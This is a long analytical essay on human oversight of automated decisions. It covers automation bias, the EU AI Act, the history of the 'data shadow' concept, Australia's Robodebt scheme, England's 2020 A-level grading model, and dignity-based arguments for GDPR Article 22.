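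Fear of blame can itself encourage rubber-stamping, as the survey of Canadian judges and lawyers suggested. Maxwell observes that a reviewer often has to explain to her manager why she rejected a recommendation, but not why she accepted one. A careful officer who wants to keep her job may reasonably defer to the machine even when she thinks it is wrong.

French public authorities can't escape legal responsibility by blaming an algorithm, because the decision legally remains theirs. The Defender of Rights finds the responsibility of individual officials less clear. It would be fairer to hold officials responsible only for what they had the time, information and power to change, and the organisation for the rest.

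### Whether better reviewers are possible

Green's argument is weaker when a system's reviewers are properly equipped. The obvious improvements are training, time, authority and audit, but they don't all help equally. Training alone seems to do too little, since it reduced deference in Skitka's second experiment but didn't end it. Reviewers' time is expensive, and organisations often buy these systems to save it. Giving reviewers authority costs less, but an officer won't use it if they must write a defence every time they disagree with the software. A lender could reduce that pressure by requiring reasons for accepting a refusal as well as for overturning one.

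The Defender of Rights mentions a more demanding arrangement, in which the official performs the same task as the algorithm and then chooses between the two results if they differ. If she reaches her own result before seeing the algorithm's, it can't influence her judgement at that stage. This would probably catch more errors than asking her to confirm a score, although it gives up most of the savings from automation.

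Audit is the most promising improvement because it can show whether the others have worked. The Defender of Rights recommends defining the reviewer's task and resources in advance and discusses proposals for regular "effectiveness tests". A lender could mix files with known correct outcomes into an officer's normal work, some with a wrong recommendation and some with a right one. The lender could then use the results to estimate *d* and *f* and calculate whether the officer's review helps. Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they rely on oversight. The test works less well where nobody knows the right answer, as with applicants whom every lender has refused.

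Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures proportionate to the risks, much as the Commission wanted in 1992. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The last requirement reflects the problem that the Commission's memorandum left unanswered, but awareness doesn't give an officer more time for each file or protect her from a displeased manager.

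The article doesn't yet apply to systems such as the lender's. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that an amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. One reason was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so developers still had no harmonised standard for human oversight.

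Effective oversight could also leave the loan applicant knowing less. *(Il)légalité de la prise de décision automatisée après SCHUFA* (De Cooman and Dejaer, 2024) argues that a decision is no longer solely automated if a human effectively reviews the individual case beforehand. The applicant then loses the GDPR's right to information about the system's logic and instead gets the AI Act's right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. She might learn that an officer considered her score along with other evidence, but not that her house moves lowered it by 70 points.

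French administrative law avoids this trade-off for public decisions. Whether a decision was fully or only partly automated, the person it concerns can request details of how much and in what way an algorithm contributed, along with other information about how it processed her case.

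## The data shadow, or the record that stands in for the person

Even a loan officer who reviews refusals conscientiously works mostly from files. She sees the applicant's debts, payments and addresses but not the applicant, so the record may still stand in for the person. The European Commission called this record a "data shadow" in 1990, when it argued that people were losing influence over decisions, but it didn't say what was wrong with the shadow itself. Bygrave later read a further worry into the Commission's remarks, that the record replaces the person as the authority on who they are.

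### Where the phrase came from

Several writers on privacy have credited the phrase "data shadow" to Alan Westin, author of the 1960s book *Privacy and Freedom*. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin also did, until he searched Westin's works and couldn't find it. In Columbia University's *Where Did "Data Shadow" Come From?* (2021), he traces it to Kerstin Anér, a Swedish member of parliament, and guesses that she first used it in 1972 or 1973. Critical Legal Thinking's *Kerstin Anér, Pioneering Thinker of Data Power* (2024) supports 1972, the year Anér published an essay called "Dataskuggan" (the data shadow). She also helped shape Sweden's 1973 data protection law, the first national law of its kind.

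Anér used the phrase to mean a record that others mistake for the person it describes. In 1974 *New Scientist* quoted her prediction that a shadow made of binary numbers would follow everyone through life. "His shadow will often be taken for himself", she said, and its inaccuracies would count against him as if they were his own. In a 1975 book she described the shadow as a two-dimensional image drawn from data registers, which people in power tend to treat as "more real and interesting than the living human being herself".

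The idea that a record displaces a person is older than both the Commission's proposal and Bygrave's article. Many people now use "data shadow" for the digital record alone, but Arvidsson (2025), in *Are Present Concerns on Artificial Intelligence Really All That New?*, argues that Anér's main concern was the human being who casts the shadow. The Commission named no source for the phrase in the passage that Bygrave quotes. The phrase could have come fairly directly from Anér, since she sometimes wrote in English and used it in an article in a 1978 OECD volume.

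The Australian consultant Roger Clarke coined the term "digital persona" in 1992. In *The Digital Persona and its Application to Data Surveillance*, Clarke (1994) defined it as a model of someone's public personality that is built from data, maintained by transactions, and meant to serve as a proxy for the individual. He considered calling it a "data shadow" but preferred "persona", the psychologist Carl Jung's word for the personality that people present to the world.

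Clarke distinguishes projected personae, which people partly control, from imposed ones, which others build. He illustrates the first with a newcomer to the United States who takes out a loan she doesn't need, just to have a credit record. In *Persona Missing, Feared Drowned*, Clarke (2013) later explained that the term covers data detailed enough to support decisions "in lieu of dealing with the individual themselves". Under this definition, the data stands in for the person, but nobody has to believe it is the truer version.

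The sociologists Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson wrote about the "data double" in 2000. They argued that once-separate surveillance systems were converging. Together, these systems turn people's bodies and movements into streams of data, then reassemble the streams into a double that organisations can examine and target. Haggerty and Ericson were mainly interested in how linked systems produce the image. Of the three terms, only Anér's includes a complaint about how much weight powerful people give to the image.

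### What Bygrave added

Bygrave writes that one can read into the Commission's comments a concern that data shadows "threaten to usurp the constitutive authority of the physical self". He presents this as an interpretation, and the Commission doesn't state it in the passages he quotes. He combines the Commission's 1990 argument about data shadows with its 1992 warning about deference to machines. If officials place too much trust in a result that a machine derives from the shadow, the shadow counts for more than the person. This is a reasonable extension of what the Commission wrote, but it is closer to Anér's view.

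Bygrave doesn't explain "constitutive authority" in the article, but it probably means the power to make something so rather than describe it. A referee uses this power to award a goal, while a spectator can only observe that the ball crossed the line. People have some of this power over themselves. A woman who says she has finished with borrowing for holidays is partly reporting a fact and partly deciding what sort of borrower she will be. If the lender treats her file as final, she is an unreliable borrower for the purposes of the loan, whatever she has decided.

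Bygrave adds that data shadows are attenuated and often misleading. A lender could fix both faults by filling in and correcting an applicant's file, but might then rely on the file even more in place of the applicant.

### Wrong, thin and inferred records

People object to records for several reasons besides displacement, in which the record stands in for the person. A record can be wrong, as when a loan applicant's file lists a stranger's debt, and the lender should then delete the entry. It can also be accurate but incomplete. A trainee doctor's file might list her three house moves without mentioning that a hospital sent her to three towns, and the lender should add that explanation.

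The lender's model lowers her score because she has moved often, and other borrowers who moved often were more likely to default. She may never have missed a payment. Her low score is therefore partly inferred from what other people did, and she could object to it even if her own file were accurate and complete.

Clarke recognised the first two problems. A persona is a simplified model, so it leaves things out, and an organisation can attach data to the wrong person. He also warned that combining sources that don't quite match can lead to false conclusions about someone, and that standard procedures are risky for people who live in unusual ways.

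A Council of Europe report distinguishes "personal" or "specific" profiling, which uses information about an individual without any inference from outside sources, from abstract profiling, which relies on such inferences. In practice, each kind often draws on the other. The lender's score, for example, uses the trainee doctor's own moves but interprets them using data about other people. In his later chapter, Bygrave borrows a description of machine-learning predictions as "educated guesses or bets". Frequent moves and default tend to occur together in the data, and the model can use that correlation without anyone knowing why it exists.

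### Robodebt and the averaged year

Australia's robodebt scheme shows how a record that lacks detail can become a wrong one. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefits alone for the other 13. Her employer correctly reports to the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 that year. The welfare department's system divides this by 26 and records her income as A$1,000 in every fortnight.

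While she was on benefits, she truthfully declared that she had no income. The system now shows A$1,000 for each of those fortnights, enough to reduce her benefit, so it calculates that the department overpaid her. Suppose that benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. An income of A$1,000 would have reduced each payment by A$450, creating a false debt of A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to A$6,435. The average is just as wrong for the months when she worked, but she claimed no benefits then, so the errors don't cancel out.

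The annual figure was correct, but it didn't show when she earned the money. Australian law based benefits on actual income in each fortnight so that people would get help when they needed it. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the main legal argument against the scheme was that averaging a year's income can't establish what someone earned in a past fortnight.

A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the system also made simpler data errors. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice because it failed to match employers' names.

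For years before robodebt, the department had compared tax and welfare records and treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year and contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer before the department claimed any money back. Under robodebt, the tax office's figure became the primary evidence, and the recipient had to disprove it. The government planned to apply this process to 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years.

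In this case, the department let a record override the woman's own account. It already held her fortnightly declarations, which were more precise than the annual figure and, in her case, true, but it preferred the annual figure because that came from another database.

People found the figure very hard to disprove. The claims went back as far as five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some recipients logged on and confirmed their annual earnings, which were correct, and the system used those figures to calculate a debt. Others never saw the letter because they had moved. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, and the system was designed to average the income of anyone who didn't respond and use the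 result to calculate any debt.

### The findings and the compensation

According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), the main findings were that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act. Holmes also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal sent to cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that income would be assessed the same way as before.

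The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services, with a clear route to review, plain explanations, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also suggested a body to audit automated decisions for fairness and usability. These measures would make wrong or incomplete records easier to find and correct, but would do less for someone who objects to a record having the final say.

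Deanna Amato, whom the robodebt scheme had pursued for a false debt, brought a test case in 2019 that led the government to admit the scheme was unlawful (The Conversation, *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*). In 2020 the government cancelled the debts based on income averaging and agreed to a settlement that iTnews put at A$1.8 billion (*Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims*). People received about A$112 million in settlement payments in 2022.

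Lawyers challenged the settlement because the royal commission had since revealed that officials tried to mislead investigations. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. The scheme affected an estimated 450,000 people and has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

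Automation was only part of the cause. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff still relied on the tax office's figure when people didn't respond, so an officer could have calculated the woman's false debt by hand. Automation let the department do this to hundreds of thousands of people, and it removed the officers who might have noticed that her income had stopped halfway through the year.

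### England's A-level grades in 2020

A-levels are the exams that most English students take at about 18 to get into university. When the pandemic forced the government to cancel them in 2020, the exams regulator, Ofqual, asked schools to estimate a grade for every student and to rank the students in each subject. Teachers tend to be generous, so Ofqual used a statistical model to standardise the results. For large classes it worked roughly as follows:

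1. Ofqual took the grades that the school's students had earned in the subject over the previous three years.
2. It adjusted them for how well this year's students had done in earlier exams, compared with their predecessors.
3. It gave out the resulting set of grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
4. It adjusted the grade boundaries across the country to keep national results close to those of earlier years.

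The adjustment in the second step used a simple formula. If *C* is the share of the school's past students who got a certain grade, the predicted share for this year is

*C* + *r*(*q* − *p*),

where *q* is the share that national data would predict for this year's students from their earlier results, *p* is the same prediction for the past students, and *r* is the proportion of this year's students whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

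Suppose 8% of a school's past students got an A or better in chemistry. National data predict 17% for this year's students and 12% for the past students, and Ofqual has earlier results for 80% of this year's class. The predicted share is 8 + 0.8 × (17 − 12), or 12%, which is three students in a class of 25. Unless the national adjustment changes the result, the student ranked fourth gets a B at best, even if her work deserves an A.

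When the results came out on 13 August, 39.1% of grades were lower than the schools' estimates. The model had lowered 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three. Students protested, and four days later the government gave them their school's estimate or the calculated grade, whichever was higher.

The fourth-ranked student's work decided her place in the ranking, but the number of As available depended heavily on students who had sat the exam before her. Her complaint would stand even if every figure in the calculation were correct. The original appeals process was of little use to her because appeals went through schools and dealt mostly with wrong or unsuitable data. A longer history of the school's results would have improved the forecast for the class without showing anything more about how good she was at chemistry.

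In very small classes, Ofqual had too little data for reliable statistics, so it used the teachers' estimates. In classes of up to about 15, it combined the estimates with statistics. A student's chance of being judged on her own work therefore depended partly on how many others were taking the subject. Small classes are more common in private schools, where the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with only about two in comprehensives. Comparing individual files would not have revealed this pattern. According to Critical Legal Thinking, Anér had argued in the 1970s that the law had to protect groups as well as individuals' privacy.

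Schools' inflated estimates were a real problem for Ofqual. Once the government accepted them, the share of A-level grades at A or above rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, which was unfair to students in other years and to those with stricter teachers. Ofqual's model could correct the overall share of high grades, but it couldn't identify which students' estimates were too high.

Ofqual said the standardisation involved no automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board officers took part in deciding the grades. The teachers influenced the result through their rankings, but nobody had to look at the fourth-ranked student's work and conclude that it deserved a B. Ofqual's position is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that a human must actively assess the outcome.

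### Individual justice and the generalisation objection

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, the computer scientist and legal scholar Reuben Binns (2022) offers a principle he calls individual justice, which would explain the student's complaint. It requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. Binns sees this as an important reason for keeping human judgement in algorithmic decisions, because a statistical model generalises from past cases, while a person can notice something relevant that nobody foresaw when designing the system. He recognises that individual justice can conflict with consistency.

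The legal scholar Frederick Schauer had already set out the main objection in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argues that all judgement relies on generalisation, even when it seems individual. One of his examples is an American rule that made airline pilots retire at sixty. Testing each pilot's health and reflexes, which seems fairer, also only predicts how he will fly, based on how people with similar results have tended to perform.

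The same is true of an exam. A student answers a few questions on one day, and the examiner assumes that people who answer them well also know the rest of the course. A teacher who calls someone "an A student" is comparing her with earlier students. Schauer's argument therefore defeats the strictest form of individual justice, which prohibits all generalisation, because no examiner or judge has ever satisfied it.

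The fourth-ranked student could accept all this and still object to the model. If she had learned more chemistry, she would probably have done better in an exam, but nothing she learned could have changed the results of students who had already left. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher call evidence sensitive if it would probably have been different had the facts been different (*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, 2012). By that definition, the school's past results aren't sensitive at all to what a student knows, whereas an exam is fairly sensitive to it.

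This gives individual justice a more modest form that survives Schauer's objection. Decision-makers may generalise, but they should rely on evidence that depends on the person they are judging. A lender comes closer to this if it judges applicants by their own payment records instead of their house moves, even if software makes the decision alone. A human teacher who thinks children from a certain estate never do well is further from it.

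Binns's point about unforeseen facts is a better reason to involve a human. But a language model can also take into account an explanation like the trainee doctor's, so the point is a stronger argument for considering new evidence than for having a human decide.

Assessing people individually also takes time. Robodebt victims can choose between a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, and an individual assessment, with payments expected to start in mid-2028. Many may sensibly choose the fixed payment. Being treated according to an average is much easier to accept when people have chosen it and it isn't used to accuse them of owing money.

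### Whether a good record should have the last word

To test the claim about displacement separately, suppose the lender's file is accurate, complete and limited to the applicant's own conduct. It gives the reason for every house move, and it shows that she missed eight payments in the last three years because she spent the money on other things. The remaining question is whether anything is wrong with treating the file as conclusive evidence that she is unreliable.

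On plain matters of fact, there is very little wrong with trusting a record over the person it describes. If the woman in the robodebt example really had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it, a payroll record should count for more than her denial. People sometimes lie about themselves and often misremember, so a principle that gave them the last word about their own income would be absurd.

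The claim is stronger for judgements of character. The applicant missed eight payments, which is a fact, but calling her unreliable is a conclusion about what those missed payments mean and whether she is still the same sort of borrower. Suppose she has recently cut up her credit cards and decided to live differently. The file can only cover what she has done so far, and whether her decision lasts depends partly on her.

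A lender could reply that it hears such promises every day and that past payments predict future ones better. That may well be true, and it would justify refusing the loan, but not treating the question of who she is as settled. The lender can judge the loan too risky because people with her history default too often. If it labels her an unreliable person and passes that label to landlords and employers, decisions that have little to do with credit start to depend on her old payments.

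The displacement argument supports fairly modest limits. An institution may rely on a good record for a particular decision, but it should let the person reopen the question when she has changed, and it should not treat the record as a general verdict on her. This fits the Commission's choice in 1992 to cover the job-seeker's personality test but not the cash dispenser.

The argument applies to human officials as well as machines, because an official can also trust a file over the person in front of him. If a lender hears an applicant out, makes a sound decision and lets her apply again next year, it is hard to say what wrong remains. Anyone who thinks she is still wronged when software judges her character needs a deeper reason, such as human dignity.

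### Fuller records and their authority

In the robodebt and A-level cases, institutions knew too little about individuals, whereas West Germany's constitutional court worried about them knowing too much. In its census judgment of 15 December 1983, the court observed that computers could store personal details without limit and retrieve them within seconds, and it warned of nearly complete personality profiles that people couldn't check. The census had been planned for that April, but many people objected, and the court suspended it before ruling on the law behind it.

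The court concluded that no piece of data was trivial any more, because its importance depended on what an authority could combine it with. An address reveals little by itself but much more when combined with a list of clinic visits. The court therefore recognised a right to "informational self-determination", meaning that people should in principle decide how others disclose and use their personal data. It allowed most of the census, which took place in 1987, but struck down a plan to let local authorities use the answers to correct their population registers.

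A nearly complete profile can still contain errors, and people may be less likely to look for them because it seems so thorough. The court also feared that people who didn't know what authorities had recorded about them would avoid unusual behaviour, and might even stop going to meetings. Clarke's example of the unnecessary loan is a milder case, in which the borrower changes her behaviour to suit the record that is supposed to describe it.

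More detailed data would still have prevented much of the harm in Australia. Employers there now report wages to the tax office every payday. A record that showed A$2,000 for 13 fortnights and nothing for the other 13 would have produced no debt. In England, marked work from throughout the course would have provided some evidence of the fourth-ranked student's own ability. But the data have to be about the person concerned, because more data about past students would only have refined the forecast for her school.

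Better records also make it harder for people to contradict them, and a simple calculation shows why. Let *e* be the share of records that are wrong. Suppose that everyone with a wrong record disputes it, and that a share *s* of people with correct records dispute theirs too, by mistake or dishonestly. The probability that someone who disputes her record is right is then

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*s*).

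Suppose an office holds records on 1,000 people. Everyone whose record is wrong complains, and so do 5% of those whose records are correct. If 10% of the records are wrong, 100 complaints are justified and 45 are not, so a complainant is right 69% of the time. If the office improves its data until only 1% of the records are wrong, 10 complaints are justified and about 50 are not, so a complainant is right only 17% of the time.

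The improvement spares 90 people a false record, but the ten who still have one will find it much harder to convince anyone, and the officials who doubt them will be reasoning correctly from the numbers. If an office stopped investigating complaints for this reason, those ten people would have no way to show that their records are wrong. The office would also have little excuse, because complaints have fallen from 145 to about 60, and checking them all now takes less than half the work.

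## The argument from human dignity

Suppose software judges the applicant unreliable and refuses her the loan. The lender's file on her is accurate, she has had a chance to explain it, and the lender tells no one else its verdict. In a 1995 essay that Bygrave later quotes, he and Berg gave a reason this might still be wrong. They argued that people's interest in having humans decide rests partly on the possibility that machines make mistakes, but also expresses a concern for personal integrity and "ultimately a concern for human dignity".

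The European Commission stated different worries: lost influence and excessive trust in machines. Neither of the passages Bygrave quotes mentions dignity, and an institution could address both worries by letting people speak and checking its results more carefully. Bygrave and Berg's reason could still apply after those improvements, so it is the clearest intrinsic reason for the rule. For comparison, Bygrave points to a recital of the directive, which says that data-processing systems "are designed to serve man" and must respect fundamental rights. That claim is much weaker, because a system that refuses risky loans cheaply also serves people, at least those who pay less for their own loans as a result.

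Bygrave and Berg rank these concerns in that sentence without explaining how a machine's judgement would offend anyone's dignity. The explanation has to come from older ideas about what people owe each other.

### Kant's formula and the German object formula

In 1785 the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. On this view, a passenger who uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home wrongs him only by ignoring that he has purposes of his own, for example by running off without paying. DRZE's *Prohibition of instrumentalization*, an entry from a German bioethics centre, likewise describes the forbidden act as using someone *solely* for purposes that aren't his own.

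This formula doesn't obviously count against automated lending. Whether a loan officer or a program assesses the applicant, the lender hopes to profit from her and she hopes to get a loan. Kant's own idea of dignity may be more helpful. In *On the Dignity of Man in Kant*, von der Pfordten (2009) points out that the *Groundwork* attaches dignity to a different formula, which concerns people's capacity to give themselves moral laws. On this reading, people have dignity because they can reason about how to act, so treating the applicant with dignity would involve treating her as someone who has reasons.

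Kant's ban on using people became part of German legal thinking after the Second World War. The 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. In the 1950s the legal scholar Günter Dürig proposed a test now called the object formula. Under this test, degrading an actual person to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity violates their dignity. "Replaceable quantity" seems to fit credit scoring best, since anyone with the applicant's data would get the same 540, although a conscientious loan officer applying the lender's rules also treats people with the same data alike.

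Bratiloveanu (2014), in *Objektformel*, dates the German constitutional court's first use of the formula to a 1970 case about telephone surveillance. The court had used very similar words a year earlier, in a case about a compulsory survey called the microcensus. The survey asked 1% of the population about their households, including who had been away on holiday for five days or more, where they had gone and what kind of accommodation they had used. A Bavarian woman refused to answer and was fined 100 marks, and a local court asked the constitutional court whether the holiday questions were constitutional.

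In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969* (1969), the judges said that treating a person as "a mere object of the state" would violate human dignity. The state may not compulsorily register and catalogue someone's entire personality, they said, even for anonymous statistics, because it would then be treating her as a commodity it could analyse in every respect. But they accepted the questions about holidays because these concerned behaviour in the outside world and didn't force anyone to reveal intimate secrets. In its census judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court (1983) applied the same test and again found that the questions did not catalogue people's personalities.

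These judgments support the rule on automated decisions only indirectly. They were about collecting information, and no decision about the Bavarian woman depended on her stay at a campsite. A state could also catalogue its citizens' personalities without machines, using clerks and index cards. In the 1970 case, the court also warned that people are often objects of social developments and of the law without losing their dignity. A taxpayer, for example, is an object of the tax system. The object formula therefore doesn't explain on its own why a *machine's* judgement would degrade someone.

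### Waldron on giving an account of oneself

Part of the explanation comes from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who treats dignity as a high rank that societies once reserved for nobles and that modern law extends to everyone. He thinks legal procedure shows that having this rank means being treated as someone who can explain herself. Officials dealing with a rabid dog or a house that may collapse examine it and decide what to do, but when they apply a rule to a person, they also have to consider her point of view on what she did.

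A lender that finds three house moves in the trainee doctor's file can ask her why she moved. If it treats the moves purely as symptoms of unreliability, it is assessing her much as an engineer assesses a cracked bridge, which can't answer questions.

So far, this supports giving her a hearing, but software could provide one by reading her explanation and changing the score. The dignity argument also concerns who listens, because on this view, giving an account of oneself means addressing someone who can accept it, reject it or be moved by it, and who also has to account for their own conduct.

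### The argument and its premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument, but their ideas can be combined as follows:

1. When someone's character or conduct is at issue in a serious judgement, dignity requires that whoever judges her recognise her as a person.
2. Only another person can give this recognition.
3. In a solely automated decision, no person considers her case.
4. A solely automated judgement of this kind therefore withholds something that others owe her.

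A person who recognises the applicant in this sense not only has correct information about her but also understands that she has a life and reasons of her own. He lets that understanding affect how he judges her, though he may still refuse the loan.

Recognition might have to come from a person, as condolences do. Suppose a widow receives a kind letter from her husband's former employer, then learns that software detected the death in a pension file, wrote the letter and posted it without anybody at the company knowing. The letter is still well written, but nobody has offered her condolences. Similarly, software could write "we have carefully considered your circumstances" to a loan applicant when nobody had considered them.

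The example makes the second premise plausible, but not the first. Condolence is valuable mainly because a person offers it, but people apply for loans mainly because they need money. It takes a separate argument to show that a lender owes its customers recognition as well as a sound decision.

The third premise follows almost directly from the definition of a solely automated decision. None of the lender's programmers considered this woman, though they may have thought hard about how to be fair to applicants in general.

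### Testing the premises on four cases

A speed camera photographs a car travelling at 62 kilometres an hour in a 50 zone, and a computer posts the fine. No person has considered the driver, yet few people would call this an insult to her dignity. The obvious explanation is that the camera measures her speed without assessing what she is like. That explanation still works if the fine is large, so whether a judgement is "serious" for this argument can't depend only on its consequences. This fits awkwardly with Article 22, which covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

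Now suppose the driver was taking a badly bleeding child to hospital. The photograph still proves how fast she drove, but somebody has to decide whether she deserves blame. If the authority had no one to hear her excuse, the complaint about recognition would be much more convincing.

A lottery involves no recognition either. If a university drew lots between two equally good candidates for its last place, the loser would have no reason to feel degraded, because the draw involves no judgement about her. In 1969 the German court similarly allowed the state to choose at random who had to answer the survey. So the lack of a human decision can't by itself be what wrongs a person, and the argument applies only where there is a judgement about them.

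Deciding a defendant's guilt by lottery would be outrageous, if only because it would convict many innocent people. The example therefore does not show that defendants are entitled to recognition. To find out whether the lack of recognition matters separately, one would have to imagine a procedure that never convicted the wrong person.

The argument is less convincing when the decision is favourable. If software approves one loan applicant and refuses another, no human has recognised either of them as a person, so the argument implies that the lender has wronged both. That is hard to believe of an ordinary loan. It is easier to believe in Bygrave's example of a candidate who gets a job solely through psychometric tests but finds them demeaning, because the tests probe her personality and she will go on working for the people who used them.

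A defender could instead narrow the argument to unfavourable judgements. Being found unreliable is a kind of criticism, and perhaps people are entitled to be criticised only by someone who has thought about them. This would explain why the approved borrower has no complaint. But it is a different argument from the original one, because it makes condemnation by a machine objectionable and approval by the same machine acceptable.

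Finally, a loan officer might glance at an applicant's address, tell her that people from her estate never pay their debts, and refuse the loan. A human has then judged her without giving her any recognition. This doesn't refute the second premise, that only people can give recognition, because people can also fail to give it. The officer could have treated her properly, and he can be ashamed and apologise, so he has failed her in a way that software can't.

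Most people would rather have software decide their case than an officer who treats them with contempt. Contempt seems to offend dignity more than a lack of recognition does, so a law that replaced the software with such an officer would harm the dignity it was meant to protect. Legislators who want to protect dignity have to care about how human officials treat people as well as whether a human decides.

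### When being judged by a machine is an insult

Bygrave's claim is more cautious than the four-step argument. He suggests that the insult of being judged by a machine might be enough to count as a significant effect under Article 15, but only "in certain circumstances", such as when the person could not reasonably have expected such a decision or when there is no reasonable justification for it.

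This limit is a sensible reading of the law. If every automated assessment insulted a person's dignity enough to affect her significantly, the requirement of a significant effect would exclude almost nothing. The limit also matches ordinary reactions. A customer who chooses a website that advertises instant automated loans can't be very surprised when no one reads her application. An employee of twenty years who learns from an automated message that software has dismissed her has much more reason to feel insulted.

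The circumstances may matter because an organisation's choice to use a machine can express an attitude towards people. Suppose a bank gives its wealthy customers a personal adviser and leaves everyone else to its software. The poorer customers could reasonably conclude that the bank doesn't think they are worth an employee's time. They would have less reason to think so if the bank's directors had to use the same software for their own mortgages. On this account, the people who chose the system are responsible for the insult, even if a machine's judgement isn't degrading in itself.

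Justification seems the better of Bygrave's two tests. If the test is what people expect, automated refusals would stop being an insult once every lender used them, merely because the practice had spread. Justification depends on the reason for automating, however common the practice is. A government has a good reason to leave officials out if software can approve flood victims' claims and get them paid within minutes. Saving twenty euros is a poor reason for a lender to let software reject a family's mortgage application.

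### Three objections

Critics have long complained that dignity is too vague to settle anything. Mahlmann, in *The Basic Law at 60*, recalls that the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer accused thoughtless moralists of using the idea to hide their lack of arguments. Schopenhauer also complained that Kant's formula about ends and means needs a fresh explanation every time anyone applies it. A later German critic called dignity a potential "Trojan horse" because judges could use it to bring their personal values into constitutional law. Two judges could easily disagree about machines, since one might think dignity requires a human official while the other thinks it is better protected if claimants don't have to face one.

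Mahlmann answers that people who quote Schopenhauer seldom accept the theory behind his criticism, a morality of pity based on the ultimate unity of all selves. That gives them less reason to cite him, but it doesn't make dignity any clearer. A stronger answer is that the argument needs only the narrower idea of recognition in serious judgements, which can be tested on cases as above. That idea is imprecise at the margins, but so is "reasonable", which courts use constantly. Schopenhauer's criticism would still apply to a legislator who relied on the word "dignity" alone.

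Another objection is that the argument would rule out harmless automation, such as software that marks multiple-choice tests, filters email or opens station gates, because nobody recognises anyone in the process. A defender can reply that the argument covers only serious judgements of character or conduct. This limit is not arbitrary, because we apply it to people too. A judge who sentenced someone without looking up would wrong her, but a cashier who scanned her shopping that way would not. Since we expect recognition from humans only on some occasions, it is reasonable to object to its absence from machines only on the same occasions.

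The reply leaves some hard cases, including the loan. A credit assessment is more personal than a ticket check but far less personal than a criminal sentence. If a lender says only that the risk is too high for its current prices, it has hardly judged the applicant's character.

The most serious objection is that a machine can protect dignity by sparing people shame. A woman claiming disability benefit, for example, may have to explain that she can't wash herself. She may much prefer typing this into a form that only software reads to telling an official in person, especially one who might dislike or doubt her. For her, being recognized by another person also means being scrutinized, and she would gladly do without both.

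A claimant who prefers to describe her illness to a machine may want privacy but still want a person to take responsibility for the result. An office could let her submit the details online and give her a human decision only if she asks for one. This is a good answer if she has a real choice, but a claimant who needs money for food can't wait four months for an official when the software decides in a day. And if claimants may decide for themselves which procedure is more degrading, dignity supports a right to request a human decision but gives no reason to forbid automated decisions for those who don't want one.

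### A constitutional reading of Article 22

Celeste and De Gregorio give dignity a larger role. They concede that neither Article 22 nor its recital names the values behind the rule, but argue that it protects dignity by putting human life above economic efficiency. They take their motto from the 1947 constitution of the German city-state of Bremen, which declares that the human being ranks higher than technology and machines. They want courts and legislators to adopt this principle openly.

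Their central argument is that people are too complex for any machine to understand fully. Even if a future machine understood 99.9% of human nature, they write, Article 22 would protect the remaining 0.1% by not letting the machine alone determine important parts of someone's life. Reducing a person to data would deny that she is unique and so violate her dignity.

Human decision-makers also have an incomplete understanding of the people they judge. If incomplete understanding violated dignity, a loan officer who has forty files to finish in a day and knows very little about each applicant would violate the dignity of them all. The argument works better if it concerns a decision-maker's awareness of how little he knows. A thoughtful officer realises that there is more to an applicant than her file and may allow for it. But a program could also flag unusual cases and request more information,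 so the difference would again have to lie in the recognition that only a person can give.

Celeste and De Gregorio also recall the Nazi concentration camps, where prisoners became serial numbers, and the constitutions that put dignity first in response. The camps are a powerful warning against treating people as numbers, but human officials and guards ran them, so the comparison gives little reason to think that a human decision-maker prevents such treatment.

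The exceptions in Article 22 create a further difficulty. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights declares dignity inviolable, copying the central wording of the German dignity clause, according to Mahlmann. Yet Article 22 allows solely automated decisions when a contract requires them, the person consents or a statute permits them. Celeste and De Gregorio ask how respect for dignity can have exceptions, and answer that the safeguards let a person demand the "re-humanisation" of the decision.

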